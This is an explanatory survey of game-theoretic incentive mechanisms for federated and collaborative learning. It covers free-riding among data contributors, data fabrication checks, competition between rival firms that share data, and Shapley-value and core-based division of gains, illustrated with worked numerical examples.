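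In *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms*, Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2026) propose a rule that, unlike a fixed minimum, adapts to differences in cost. Every pair of organisations exchanges data one for one, up to the amount collected by whichever has less. If four hospitals collect the same number of samples and one of them drops a sample, it also loses one from each of the other three, so its effort in collecting that sample is worth four times as much to it as it would be without the exchange.

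It is then an equilibrium for all four hospitals to collect the same number of samples, anywhere from 25 to 50, and all four prefer 50. If one hospital's cost is 4 per sample and the others' is 1, the high-cost hospital collects 25 samples in the best equilibrium and the others collect about 49 each. The high-cost hospital gets access to 100 samples and the others to 173. Every hospital does better than it would alone, with the high-cost hospital's loss falling from 400 to 200 and the others' from 200 to 107.

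Hakim and colleagues prove that no change to the best equilibrium can benefit one organisation without making another worse off. Organisations also have no reason to lie about their costs, provided that somebody can hold them to the amounts they are assigned. The rule is meant for exchanging records, which federated learning is supposed to avoid. A coordinator could imitate it by training a separate model for each member on the data that member has earned, but this would take many more training runs.

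### Accuracy shaping

Karimireddy and colleagues offer a different remedy, *accuracy shaping*, in which a member's model gets better as the member contributes more. Let a(m) be the value of the accuracy that m samples produce, c the member's cost per sample, and m* the number it would collect alone. The coordinator announces a schedule with three parts:

1. A member that contributes up to m* samples receives a model no better than it could train on its own data.
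2. For each sample beyond m*, the model improves by slightly more than the sample costs. A member that contributes m samples receives accuracy a(m*) + (c + ε)(m − m*), where ε is a tiny bonus.
3. Once this line reaches the accuracy of a model trained on everybody's data, the member receives that model.

In the second part, each additional sample benefits a member slightly more than it costs, so the member keeps contributing until it reaches the third part. In equilibrium, all members do this and receive the full model. This requires everyone to believe that the coordinator would hand out a weaker model, although it never has to.

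The schedule has a single equilibrium. As ε shrinks towards zero, no other schedule yields more data while leaving every member at least as well off as it would be alone. In Karimireddy and colleagues' running example, when there are three or more identical members, each contributes between 1.5 and 3 times as much data as it would collect alone.

The schedule gets this data by taking the members' entire gain. It makes each of the four hospitals collect about 187 samples, for a pool of 746. Each hospital's loss from error falls to 13, but collecting the data adds 187, which brings the total to 200, the same as a hospital loses alone. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this holds in general, and point out that the benefit goes to the people who use the model. A regulator that wants safer cars may be happy with this, but the hospitals would prefer a pool of 200 samples, which would halve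 their losses. Members that gain nothing from a coalition have little reason to defend it.

The coordinator needs to know each member's cost per sample, or have a way to check it. It also needs to know how accuracy depends on data and how much genuine data each member contributed. Members have an incentive to overstate their costs, since a higher c brings a lower starting point and a bigger improvement per sample. Karimireddy and colleagues also design schedules that make it best for members to report their costs truthfully when nobody can check them, but the coordinator must then leave some of the gain with the members.

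Accuracy shaping can make a task possible that would be too costly for any one member, if enough members share the cost. There is still an equilibrium in which nobody contributes, but the coordinator can rule out that equilibrium by committing some data of its own.

Limiting a member to a weaker final model is difficult in federated learning, because members normally receive the current shared model in every round and could keep a better one from an earlier round. Huang, Karimireddy and Jordan (2023), in *Evaluating and Incentivizing Diverse Data Contributions in Collaborative Learning*, suggest hiding the intermediate models with encrypted software or secure hardware, unless the members can trust each other to follow the procedure. They also extend the approach to members who care about different populations, such as national registries of rare cancers. Each registry then chooses which cases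 to collect as well as how many.

Rewards computed from the Shapley value also depend on contributions, but they are usually designed on the assumption that members are willing to contribute their data.

### Fabricated data

All these rules reward the quantity of data, which a member can fake. Under the minimum-contribution rule, a hospital could invent 50 samples, receive the other hospitals' 150 real ones and use only those. Its loss would be 67 instead of 100, and the others' estimates would include 50 made-up values. Simple checks may not catch this, because a hospital can collect a few real samples, fit a distribution to them and generate as many plausible ones as it needs.

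Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy therefore test whether a submission agrees with the other members' data. With 16 hospitals and the same costs as before, each should collect 25 samples, and the procedure for hospital A is as follows:

1. The coordinator takes the 375 samples that the other hospitals submitted, picks 25 at random and gives them to A unchanged.
2. It compares the average of A's submission with the average of those 25.
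3. It adds random noise to the other 350 samples before handing them over. The variance of the noise is proportional to the square of the difference between the two averages.
4. It tells A how much noise it added, and A computes a weighted average that gives noisy samples less weight.

An average of 25 real samples is usually close to the others' average. If A collects only five samples and generates 20 more from them, its average is no more reliable than that of the five, so on average it receives at least three times as much noise as it would with 25 real samples. Inventing data doesn't help either, because A doesn't know the true average that the invented data would have to match.

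Under the procedure, honest contribution is an equilibrium, every member does at least as well as it would alone, and the total loss is at most twice the optimum. For the 16 hospitals, the optimum is 800, so the loss is at most 1,600, compared with 1,700 under free pooling. With 100 hospitals, the loss would be at most 4,000, compared with 10,100 under free pooling. For groups of up to four, the procedure pools the data, because free-riding does little damage in groups that small.

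This protection also gives honest members noisier data. Two honest samples differ by chance, so the coordinator adds noise even when nobody cheats, and the variance of that noise is on average at least twice that of the samples. Accuracy shaping, by contrast, applies its penalty only if a member doesn't comply. Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy can bring the total loss as close to the optimum as they like if members have to use the coordinator's final estimate and can't compute their own. They compare this restriction to federated systems that install the finished model directly on a member's device. An organisation with its own data scientists is harder to restrict in this way.

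The test also relies on all members sampling from the same distribution. A hospital with unusual patients would get extra noise even if it reported its data truthfully. Data heterogeneity already makes the shared model less suitable for such a hospital, and the noise would disadvantage it further.

*Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) allows for some heterogeneity and uses payments instead of noise. It measures how far a member's mix of labels is from a reference mix. If the reference is half "urgent" and half "not urgent", a hospital with an 80–20 split has a distance of 0.3. Members can work to collect a more balanced dataset. The coordinator then pays each member according to how its model compares with another member's, a method called peer prediction. In the experiments, no member gained by reducing its effort when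 the others did not. But the coordinator must know the right mix and have money for the payments.

### Payments between members

Members can fund the incentive payments themselves, so that the payments add up to zero. Schemes of this kind go back to work by Aniket Murhekar and colleagues, and any equilibrium in which members contribute maximises a chosen measure of their joint welfare. *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning* (2026) takes that work as its starting point.

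The four identical hospitals could use a simple version in which each receives 0.75 for every sample it contributes and pays 0.25 for every sample another hospital contributes. A sample then costs its collector 0.25, so the hospitals keep adding data until 10,000/M² falls to 0.25, at M = 200. If each contributes 50 samples, it receives 37.50 and pays 37.50, so no money changes hands overall. A hospital that contributed nothing while the others still contributed 50 each would owe them 37.50.

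Money for rewards can also come from outside buyers. *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects* (2026) lets an organisation obtain the model by helping to train it or by buying it, and uses the buyers' payments to reward those who helped. Both schemes need a budget and a contract, which hospitals may find harder to arrange than an exchange of models.

### Cooperation over many rounds

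Organisations that retrain a model every month can also base their future conduct on how the others behave now. Zhang, Ma and Chen (2021), in *Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, model this as a repeated game. In the model, the organisations already hold datasets of equal size and choose how many records to use in each training project. Using a record takes computing power.

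In a single project, each member has a threshold for the total data contributed by all members, above which it would not benefit from adding more of its own. The threshold is higher for members that value accuracy more or have lower computing costs. Suppose five banks have 100 records each, and their thresholds are 300, 260, 230, 150 and 80. The first two banks contribute all their records, the third contributes 30, which brings the total to 230, and the last two contribute none. Zhang and colleagues prove that in equilibrium at most one member contributes only part of its data, and every other member either contributes all of it or free rides.

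When the project repeats indefinitely, some free riders can do better by contributing. Zhang and colleagues construct an agreement under which these members contribute and every member is better off than if the project ran only once. If anyone breaks the agreement, all members go back to the selfish equilibrium. Members that value accuracy very little relative to their computing costs may still free ride.

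The four hospitals will keep to an agreement to collect 50 samples each only if they care enough about later rounds. Under the agreement, each hospital loses 100 per round. If one contributed nothing, it would lose only 67 in that round, 33 less. But if the others then went back to free pooling with 25 samples each, it would lose 125 in every later round, 25 more than under the agreement. It therefore keeps to the agreement if it gives each round at least 57% of the weight it gives the previous one. If the others would expel it instead, it would lose 200 in every later round, and a weight of 25% would be enough.

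In simulations, the agreement reduced the number of free riders by up to 99.3% and increased the data used by up to 82.3%. The 99.3% figure must come from averages or from groups much larger than ten organisations, because in a single run with ten, removing one free rider changes the number by at least 10%.

The agreement depends on members noticing when somebody breaks it. Zhang and colleagues assume that members report their updates truthfully and that the coordinator can verify contributions, for instance with secure hardware. They also assume the game has no last round. With a fixed end date, nobody has a reason to contribute more than the selfish amount in the final round. Since the single-project equilibrium in their model is normally unique, the threat of punishment then fails in the round before as well, and so on back to the first round.

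Chen, Hu and Jiang (2022), in *Social Welfare Maximization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, look for a solution that needs no agreement. In their model, organisations choose how many training rounds to join, and nobody trains at equilibrium if training alone isn't worthwhile for any of them. *Alliance Makes Difference?* (2022) also finds a social dilemma in this kind of public-goods game. Chen, Hu and Jiang show that one organisation can set the group's long-run total payoff by choosing its own participation at random, with probabilities that depend on what everyone did last time. In simulations with ten organisations, the total settled at the same value whatever the other nine did.

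This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it has to hold even when the other nine organisations never train, which is one of the simulated cases. The total that one organisation can guarantee is therefore no higher than what it can achieve by doing all the work itself. The model also doesn't explain why a selfish organisation would take on this role, since it would control the group's total but not its own share.

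### Contributors with different data

When members have different data, how much a sample helps a member depends on who supplies it. In *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025), each member needs the model's error on its own data to be below a limit ε with high probability. Each member could meet this target alone, but wants to meet it at the lowest possible cost to itself.

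Their example has two members, Alice and Bob, who each want a model with an error rate of at most ε = 1%. Alice's cases are 98% type A and 2% type B, and Bob's are the reverse. A model that gets either type wrong misses both targets, because its error rate is at least 2% for each member.

If Alice and Bob label one case each, they have a 96% chance of covering both types, so two samples are enough when the required probability is 95%. If Bob contributes nothing, Alice needs about 149 samples to be 95% sure of seeing a type B case. This is also an equilibrium, because Bob already meets his target without contributing and Alice would miss hers if she cut back.

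Alice and Bob could agree on the low-cost equilibrium, but in other cases none exists. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even the best equilibrium can cost arbitrarily many times more than full cooperation. They show this for specially constructed cases, and the ratio they establish grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so it rises slowly as the targets become stricter. There may also be no *pure* equilibrium, in which each member settles on a definite amount. Whatever amounts the members choose, at least one of them then wants to change. An equilibrium in which members choose their amounts at random always exists, but a consortium would find it hard to budget for random contributions.

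Even a planner with full information would struggle to find the lowest-cost set of contributions, because the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Checking whether a given number of samples is enough for a single member is also NP-hard. Procaccia and colleagues therefore use a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation that computers solve quickly, to find contributions that are good enough. If the planner is choosing among 1,000 candidate models and wants 95% certainty, the cost is at most 3.3 times the minimum.

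For this calculation, each member reports how often pairs of candidate models would disagree on its data. It doesn't have to send any records, but with 1,000 candidates it could have to report up to a million numbers. A member might also lie about its data to get a smaller assignment.

Procaccia and colleagues remove the temptation to lie by paying each member the cost of its samples, plus or minus a constant. A member then doesn't care how many samples it is assigned, only whether the model meets its target. Telling the truth ensures that the model does, so no member can gain by lying, a property called strategy-proofness. Procaccia and colleagues also show that, for two members and under certain conditions, no other payment based on contributions is strategy-proof.

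Someone has to fund the scheme. The planner can recover part of the cost from members by making the constant negative, which amounts to charging an entry fee, or from later users of the model. The planner must also know the cost per sample, perhaps from a fixed-price labelling contract.

### Adjusting contributions during training

*Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian, 2026) presents a method in which members search for an equilibrium in their data contributions while training the shared model. In each round, the coordinator sends out the model and a list of how much data each member is using. Each member trains on a random subset of its data, then raises or lowers the amount it uses by a step, depending on whether the benefit of using slightly more would exceed the cost. It returns its updated model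 and new amount, and the coordinator uses the new amounts as weights in the next average.

If each member's payoff responds strongly enough to its own contribution, there is a single equilibrium, and the contributions' distance from it shrinks by at least a fixed percentage each round. At 10% per round, for example, less than a tenth of the distance would remain after 22 rounds. Maleki and colleagues prove that the model converges at the same time as the contributions. When there are several equilibria, they add a gradually fading correction that steers members towards the one with the highest welfare, without payments. In tests on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), members' contributions settled and the model's accuracy was competitive with other methods.

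The algorithm finds an equilibrium but doesn't remove the reasons for free-riding. The four hospitals would still pool 100 samples. Choosing a different equilibrium wouldn't reduce their total loss, which is 500 however those samples are divided among them. To reduce free-riding, a coordinator would have to combine the algorithm with payments or a contribution rule.

### Data that organisations already hold

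Hospitals and banks already collect data in their ordinary work, so it seems unrealistic to model them as paying to collect it for training. Most of the researchers, however, define cost more broadly. Procaccia and colleagues include computing, bandwidth, the work of curating data and the risk to privacy. Karimireddy and colleagues say that their cost per sample can represent the privacy risk of revealing that sample. In Zhang and colleagues' model, members start with full databases.

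These models fit the preparation of existing data well. A hospital has to clean and label old records before they are useful for training. Preparing 100 records improves its own model as well as the shared one, so it faces the same choice as a hospital deciding whether to collect 100 new samples.

Exposure is different, because a hospital can use its own records without exposing them. Suppose the four hospitals already have 100 usable records each, and a hospital loses 0.50 in privacy risk for each record it shares. Alone, each loses 100 from error and nothing from exposure. If all four share everything, each loses 25 from error and 50 from exposure, 75 in total. But if one hospital shares nothing while the other three share everything, it can combine their 300 records with its own 100 and lose only 25.

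Whatever the others do, sharing costs this hospital 50 and gives it no information that it couldn't get from its records in private. So nobody shares, and all four have a loss of 100. Free-riding is therefore worse than in the original illustration, where the hospitals gathered 100 samples between them. In federated learning, a free rider could get much of the same benefit by downloading the shared model and training it further on its own records.

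A minimum contribution would work here too. If a hospital has to share all 100 records to receive the model, it loses 75 by joining and 100 by staying out. Contracts that fix each member's contribution in advance can have the same effect.

Some costs don't depend on the number of records. A legal review or a software installation may cost about the same for 1,000 records as for 100,000. Once a hospital has paid for these, each further record is cheap, so its main decision is whether to join. Karimireddy and colleagues say they can extend accuracy shaping to cover such fixed costs. These models leave out the harm a member does to itself by helping a rival.

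Contributions are also harder to check when organisations already own the data. A coordinator may be able to count the records a hospital uses, but it can't see the ones the hospital withholds. A hospital could meet a quota of 100 records with its most routine cases and save the rare ones for its own model.

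## Models in which the members are competitors

Two hospitals in distant cities can train a model together at little risk, but two banks that lend in the same city compete for customers. If the banks jointly train a model to predict bad loans, each improves its own model but also helps its competitor. A member's profit rises with the quality of its own model and falls with the quality of its rival's, so it can gain accuracy and still lose money. Rivals do sometimes train together, as drug companies have done, and the models of competition in this section show when that could be profitable.

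### The profits of two rivals

*Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) breaks the decision of whether to share data into three parts. Its running example is a city where a few taxi firms use data on demand and traffic to schedule drivers.

1. The market model describes what customers buy and what each firm earns. If two firms sell quantities q₁ and q₂, the first can charge a price of 1 − q₁ − γq₂. The number γ measures how similar the products are. At 0, customers treat them as unrelated, and near 1 they treat them as almost interchangeable.
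2. The data model describes how data improves the business. A firm that trains on n records has a cost per unit of c(n) = a + b/n^β, where a is the cost with a perfect model. A small β means a hard learning task.
3. The sharing scheme sets out what the firms can agree to. In the simplest scheme, they share all their data if both expect a higher profit, and otherwise share nothing.

In quantity competition, each firm decides how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy it all. In price competition, each firm sets its price, and customers decide how much to buy. Under quantity competition, firm i's profit is

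profitᵢ = [(2 − γ − 2cᵢ + γcⱼ) / (4 − γ²)]²

Firm i therefore earns more when its own cost cᵢ falls and less when its rival's cost cⱼ falls, especially if the products are similar.

Suppose one taxi firm has 7 million trip records and the other has 3 million. Let a = 0.3, b = 0.42 and β = 1, with records counted in millions. The table gives profits multiplied by 1,000.

| | Cost per unit | Profit with similar products (γ = 0.8) | Profit with distinct products (γ = 0.2) |
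|---|---|---|---|
| Larger firm, no sharing | 0.360 | 61.3 | 87.0 |
| Smaller firm, no sharing | 0.440 | 32.7 | 62.8 |
| Either firm, full sharing | 0.342 | 55.2 | 89.5 |

Sharing lowers the larger firm's cost in both markets. But when the products are similar, the firm loses 10% of its profit because its rival's cost falls much further.

### Similar products and hard tasks

Under quantity competition, firm i gains from full sharing if

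(2 − γ)(cᵢ − c_shared) > γ(cⱼ − cᵢ)

The left side of the condition reflects the firm's own saving, and the right side reflects the cost advantage it gives up. The smaller firm has no advantage to lose, so it always gains. The larger firm gains only if its rival brings enough data. Under price competition, 2 − γ − γ² replaces 2 − γ, which makes the condition harder to meet. The next table shows the smallest share of the combined data that the rival must hold for the larger firm to gain.

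| Product similarity γ | Quantity competition, easier task (β = 1) | Quantity competition, harder task (β = 0.5) | Price competition, easier task | Price competition, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 24% | 20% | 24% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 31% | 35% | 32% |
| 0.8 | 39% | 37% | 43% | 42% |

Sharing data is more attractive to firms when their products are more distinct, because fewer customers switch when a rival improves. It is also more attractive when the task is harder, because additional records still help a firm that already has many. On an easy task, the larger firm's own data has already brought its cost close to the minimum. In these examples, task difficulty matters much less than product similarity.

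Tsoy and Konstantinov also simulated markets with three or four firms. The firm with the most data proposes coalitions first, and a coalition forms only if every invited firm accepts. Across 10,000 random markets per setting, coalitions were smaller on average when products were more similar or tasks were easier. All these results assume that the firms' data come from the same distribution.

### Sharing part of the data, or paying for it

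The larger taxi firm might agree to share some of its records even if it would refuse to share them all. Tsoy and Konstantinov predict the outcome with the *Nash bargaining solution*, the agreement that maximises the product of the two firms' gains over having no agreement. They find that the smaller firm shares everything and the larger one often shares only a fraction.

In the example with similar products, the larger firm would share about 10% of its records. Profits would rise from 61.3 to 63.5 for the larger firm and from 32.7 to 37.0 for the smaller. With distinct products, the larger firm would share most of its records. A very small partner gets almost nothing. When β = 1, halving the partner's size cuts the fraction it receives to about an eighth of what it was. As with Hakim and colleagues' one-for-one exchange, a federation could copy this bargain only by training a different model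 for each firm.

The smaller firm could also pay the larger one to take part. Under full sharing with similar products, the larger firm loses 6.1 and the smaller firm gains 22.5, so the smaller firm could cover that loss and still gain. *Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies such subsidies between two firms that compete on price. It finds that subsidies change the outcome only when the products are moderately similar. When products are less similar, the larger firm joins without a subsidy, and when they are nearly interchangeable, the smaller firm gains too little to cover the larger firm's loss.

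In their model, data improves the product instead of cutting costs, yet the condition for joint training is algebraically the same as Tsoy and Konstantinov's for price competition. If the improvement grows with the square root of the data, a firm with 100 units of data will train with a firm that has 10 only if γ is below 0.13, while a firm with 30 units will train with that same partner if γ is below 0.48. The quality of the products before training does not affect the decision. Customers always benefit when the firms train together.

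*Cooperate to Compete* (Nguyen, Huynh and Pham, 2026) adds payments to a model in which firms decide how much synthetic data to generate. Synthetic data can fill gaps in a firm's own records, but generating it takes computing time and helps rivals. In experiments on three image datasets, stronger competition led firms to generate less data and lowered their total payoff. Payments to the firms whose models had lower error on their own data increased both data generation and total payoff, by amounts that varied between datasets. A coordinator could instead use an algorithm that keeps rivals in separate groups, but the rivals would then no longer benefit from each other's data.

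### A limit on lost market share

A bank's managers may care more about market share than about forecast profit. In *MarS-FL*, Wu and Yu (2021) call a market *δ-stable* if joint training reduces no member's market share by more than δ. They calculate how much each member's model must improve for the market to be δ-stable.

In their model, some customers are loyal, some leave the market and the rest choose again, along with customers who are new to the market. Those who choose are divided among the firms in proportion to each firm's share of the total improvement in model performance. A firm with market share s therefore needs at least this share of the total improvement:

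(s − δ − L) / F

Here L is the firm's loyal customers as a fraction of the new market, and F is the fraction of the new market that chooses afresh. If the result is negative, the firm needs no improvement.

Suppose two banks have 70% and 30% of a market. Of each bank's customers, 80% are loyal and 2% leave the market, while new customers add 10% to the market's original size. With δ at 5 percentage points, the larger bank needs at least 51% of the total improvement and the smaller one at least 11%. The coordinator can divide the remaining 39% or so as it likes, and Wu and Yu call this remainder the market's "friendliness" to federated learning. If δ is zero, the banks need exactly 70% and 30%, which leaves no remainder.

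Giving every member the same model, as is usual, can easily exceed the limit on lost market share. If the larger bank's error rate falls from 10% to 8% and the smaller bank's from 16% to 8%, the larger bank gets only a fifth of the total improvement, and its market share drops from 70% to 57%. To keep the loss within 5 points, the coordinator would have to give the smaller bank a model with an error rate of about 14%.

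Wu and Yu report that federated learning is viable in a wide range of markets, by which they mean only that some division of the improvement would satisfy every firm. Such a division always exists when all firms have equally loyal customers, as they do in the numerical tests. Customers in their framework respond to how much a model has improved, not to how good it is, so a poor model that has improved a lot attracts more of them than an excellent one that has not changed. Tsoy and Konstantinov object that the framework doesn't explain how model quality affects the market, and so can't predict whether a coalition will benefit a firm.

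### Training without losing revenue

*Defection-Free Collaboration between Competitors in a Learning System* (Werner, Karimireddy and Jordan, 2024) models two firms that sell predictions and differ only in the quality of their models. All customers would choose the better model at equal prices, but some care more about quality than others. The weaker firm can therefore survive by charging less.

Write H for the quality of the stronger firm's model and L for the weaker's. Once both firms have set their best prices, their revenues are

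stronger firm: 4H²(H − L) / (4H − L)²

weaker firm: HL(H − L) / (4H − L)²

Both contain the factor H − L. If the models are equally good, the firms undercut each other until prices and revenues reach zero. The table applies the formulas to an invented example in which training on both firms' data can raise quality to 0.95. Revenues are again multiplied by 1,000.

| Arrangement | Stronger firm's quality | Weaker firm's quality | Stronger firm's revenue | Weaker firm's revenue |
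|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.80 | 0.40 | 131 | 16.3 |
| Both share fully | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the weaker firm shares | 0.95 | 0.40 | 172 | 18.1 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 0.95 | 0.44 | 163 | 18.9 |

The weaker firm gains by helping only its rival, because the stronger firm then moves further upmarket and raises its price, which lets the weaker firm raise its own.

Werner and colleagues designed an algorithm that leads to the bargaining solution without reducing either firm's revenue in any round:

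1. The stronger firm updates its model, using feedback from the weaker firm on how the model performs on the weaker firm's data. This raises both firms' revenues.
2. The firms calculate how good the weaker model can become before the stronger firm's revenue falls below its level in the previous round.
3. The weaker firm updates its model with the stronger firm's feedback and stops at that limit, or earlier if it has reached its quality in the bargaining solution.

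The stronger model must not improve too fast, or it will reach its maximum before the weaker one catches up. In the proof, its quality rises by at most about 3% per round. The algorithm also can't reach the bargaining solution if the weaker model starts better than that solution allows. In a test on handwritten digits, with 1,000 training images per firm, both firms' revenues rose.

"Defection-free" here means that no firm loses revenue by taking part. In the example, the stronger firm would still earn more (172 instead of 163) if it accepted help without giving any. Werner and colleagues assume that both firms exchange information honestly, so real firms would need a contract or a trusted coordinator. The collapse to zero also depends on the products differing only in quality. If customers have other reasons to prefer one firm, as in the taxi example with γ below 1, both firms can still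 make a profit with equally good models.

### An incumbent and an entrant

Huang, Dachille and Liu (2024), in *Technical Report*, model how a monopolist decides whether to train with a new competitor. In the first of two periods, the incumbent sells a service based on its own model. In the second, an entrant arrives, and the two companies decide whether to train together before they compete on price. Each customer buys at most once, and customers differ in which company suits them better.

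The companies train together only if both expect a higher profit. Huang and colleagues prove that they may refuse even when joint training would improve both models, because a better model at one company forces the other to lower its price.

Huang and colleagues then trained image classifiers and used the measured accuracies as the quality of each company's service. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, joint training raised accuracy from 19.0% and 17.9% to 32.8% when the companies had similar data, and they chose to collaborate. On HAM10000, a set of skin images, the companies refused to collaborate in all four cases, including one in which joint training raised accuracy from 76.3% and 76.9% to 80.5%. This agrees with Tsoy and Konstantinov's finding that harder tasks favour sharing. But whether a gain of about four percentage points is enough depends on how much customers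 care about quality, price and personal fit, and Huang and colleagues assumed equal weights for all three.

An incumbent that expects to collaborate may also price its early service so high that nobody buys it. Customers then wait for the better model and pay more for it. If the incumbent doesn't expect to collaborate, it charges less and sells to most customers before the entrant arrives. The high early price makes sense only if customers buy once. A bank with long-standing customers would have little reason to turn them away for a year.

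### Whether rivals contribute honestly

Firms that have agreed to train together may still hold back data or send misleading updates. Meng and colleagues find that such firms contribute all their data, whereas Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues find that competitors have an incentive to corrupt the updates they send.

Meng and colleagues call the firm with less data a "free rider", even though it contributes all its data. In their model, both firms' products improve by an amount that depends on the total data in the pool, so a firm that withholds a record worsens both products equally. Since its profit depends more on its own product's quality than on its rival's, withholding data never increases its profit. Wu and Yu also conclude that contributing everything is best, but they assume that a member's extra data improves only its own model, which is hard to reconcile with the members sharing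 a model.

*Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) studies firms that want to estimate an average accurately and want their rivals to estimate it badly. Each firm sends the average of its own records to a coordinator, which returns the average of all the submissions. Suppose there are five firms, and firm A sends 60 when its true average is 10. The combined average is too high by 50/5 = 10. A knows this and subtracts 10, but the others don't know and can't correct it.

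Lying therefore harms A's rivals without harming A, however much A cares about its own accuracy. A larger random distortion harms them more, so A wants to distort its figure further as long as the others give any weight to the combined average. Dorner and colleagues prove that no equilibrium exists in which all the distortions are finite, and that rational firms would get no benefit from learning together.

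In both models, a firm gains when its rival's machine-learning model gets worse, so rivalry alone can't explain the disagreement. The disagreement comes from whether a firm can keep a better machine-learning model for itself than the one it helps to build, which the firms in Meng and colleagues' model can't do. If they could add their withheld records back in after joint training, contributing would help only the rival, and they would contribute nothing.

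A newer model, from *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026), supports this explanation. In it, firms send copies of their records to a central pool and keep the originals. A firm that declares fewer records than it has can still train on all of them, so its own model gets only slightly worse, while its rivals' models may get much worse. Whether the firm gains from this depends on how the pooled data is shared out.

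Real federated learning lies between the two assumptions. A member that withholds records can still use them on the finished model, but removing the effects of its false updates is harder, because an early distortion changes every later update from the other members. When Dorner and colleagues extend their analysis to many rounds of training, they assume a firm can correct only the noise it added in the final round.

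### Making honesty pay

Dorner and colleagues propose a fine proportional to the squared distance between a firm's submission and the average submission. The coordinator divides each fine among the other firms, so honest firms expect to pay nothing overall. With five firms, adding random noise with a variance of 25 raises each rival's expected squared error by 1 and costs the sender an expected 15 times the fine's rate. Any rate above 1/15 therefore makes honesty the best strategy if the firms value money and accuracy on the same scale.

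If payments are impossible, the coordinator can return a noisier result to a firm whose submission looks suspicious, much as in Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy's procedure. This works only if every firm gives the coordinator's result some weight, because a firm that ignores the result loses nothing when it is noisier. Dorner and colleagues originally left out this condition, and discovered the error when they used a language model to try to formalise their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

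They tested the fines by training classifiers on handwritten characters and on tweets. A third of the writers added noise to their updates, and when the fines were high enough, those writers did best by adding almost no noise. On the handwriting data, 90% of honest writers paid less than 0.006 on average, while heavy noise raised the model's error measure by 0.042. The writers' rewards counted only the damage to the model and the fines, which makes this a demanding test of deterrence. But three randomly chosen writers took part in each round, which is closer to a network of phones than to a fixed group of companies.

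Colin-Mourre and colleagues rely on the sharing rule instead of fines. In their model, a firm's profit is its market share multiplied by its precision, the chance that a visiting customer accepts its offer. Their contract gives each firm enough data to raise its precision by the same percentage. The firm with the most data receives all the other firms' data, and the others receive less. Suppose precision is n/(n + 1), where n is the firm's number of records in millions, and two firms have 7 and 3 million. The larger firm receives all 3 million of its rival's records, and the smaller one receives about 0.53 million. This raises both firms' precision by 3.9%, so neither takes customers from the other.

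Under the contract, no firm can gain by declaring fewer records than it has if each additional record helps less than the one before. Colin-Mourre and colleagues tested this on hotel bookings from Expedia, divided among 2 to 10 simulated firms. The contract raised profits by between 8% and 68%, with the largest gains on hard prediction tasks and among firms of similar size. The benefit of extra data did not always shrink as the proof requires, but a firm acting alone could gain at most 0.038% by under-declaring. When two firms under-declared at once, the largest gain was 1.4%.

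Like one-for-one exchange, the contract applies to actual records, not model updates. A firm must hand over whatever it declares, so it can't declare records it doesn't have, although this doesn't rule out fabricated records.

### Competition law

Rivals may also face legal limits on what they tell each other. The EU's highest court has ruled that competitors can break competition law by exchanging information, even without evidence of actual harm (Mason Hayes & Curran, *Information Exchange with Competitors*). The case concerned Portuguese banks that had shared credit spreads, risk variables and lending figures for more than ten years (Noerr, *Growing antitrust risk of information exchanges*). EU and UK guidance now also covers data pooling (A&O Shearman, *Antitrust and information exchange*).

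These rules apply to information exchange in general, and the law firms do not discuss federated learning. Banks that train a credit model together would still need advice on whether the model updates, or the finished model, could reveal how a rival sets its lending terms.

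## Valuing each member's data and dividing the gain

Members that earn money from a shared model need a rule for dividing that money, whether or not they are rivals. The best-known rules come from the theory of transferable-utility games.

### The Shapley value

These rules start from a value function, v. For any group S of members, v(S) is the total the group could earn by training without the others. An empty group earns nothing. The amount to divide is v(N), where N is the grand coalition of all members.

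This example uses invented numbers, in thousands of euros. Hospitals A, B and C earn nothing alone. A and B could earn 90 together, A and C could earn 60, and B and C would earn nothing. All three together could earn 100.

Each hospital's payment is its Shapley value. This is the amount by which the hospital raises the total when it joins, averaged over all the orders in which the hospitals could join one at a time.

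| Order of joining | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| B, A, C | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 58.3 | 28.3 | 13.3 |

For n members, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain member i, and |S| is the number of members in S. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

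The usual argument for the Shapley value is that no other rule has all four of these properties, which Acharya and de Raaij (2026), in *Feature Attribution*, set out in lecture notes for a Harvard course:

- Efficiency: the payments add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: two members that add the same amount to every group get the same payment.
- Null player: a member that never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the members run two projects, each member's payment for both together is the sum of its payments for each.

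Acharya and de Raaij find the Shapley value's additivity axiom harder to justify than its symmetry or null-player axioms. None of the four Shapley axioms is about whether members want to stay.

### The core

The core contains every core-stable division of the money. If xᵢ is member i's payment, a division is in the core when the payments add up to v(N) and, for every group S,

Σ xᵢ ≥ v(S), summed over the members of S

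In the illustration, a stable division must give A and B at least 90 between them, so C can get at most 10. It must also give A and C at least 60, so B can get at most 40. The Shapley value gives C 13.3, which leaves A and B with 86.7. They could earn 90 by leaving together, so the division is unstable, although it is fair in Shapley's sense.

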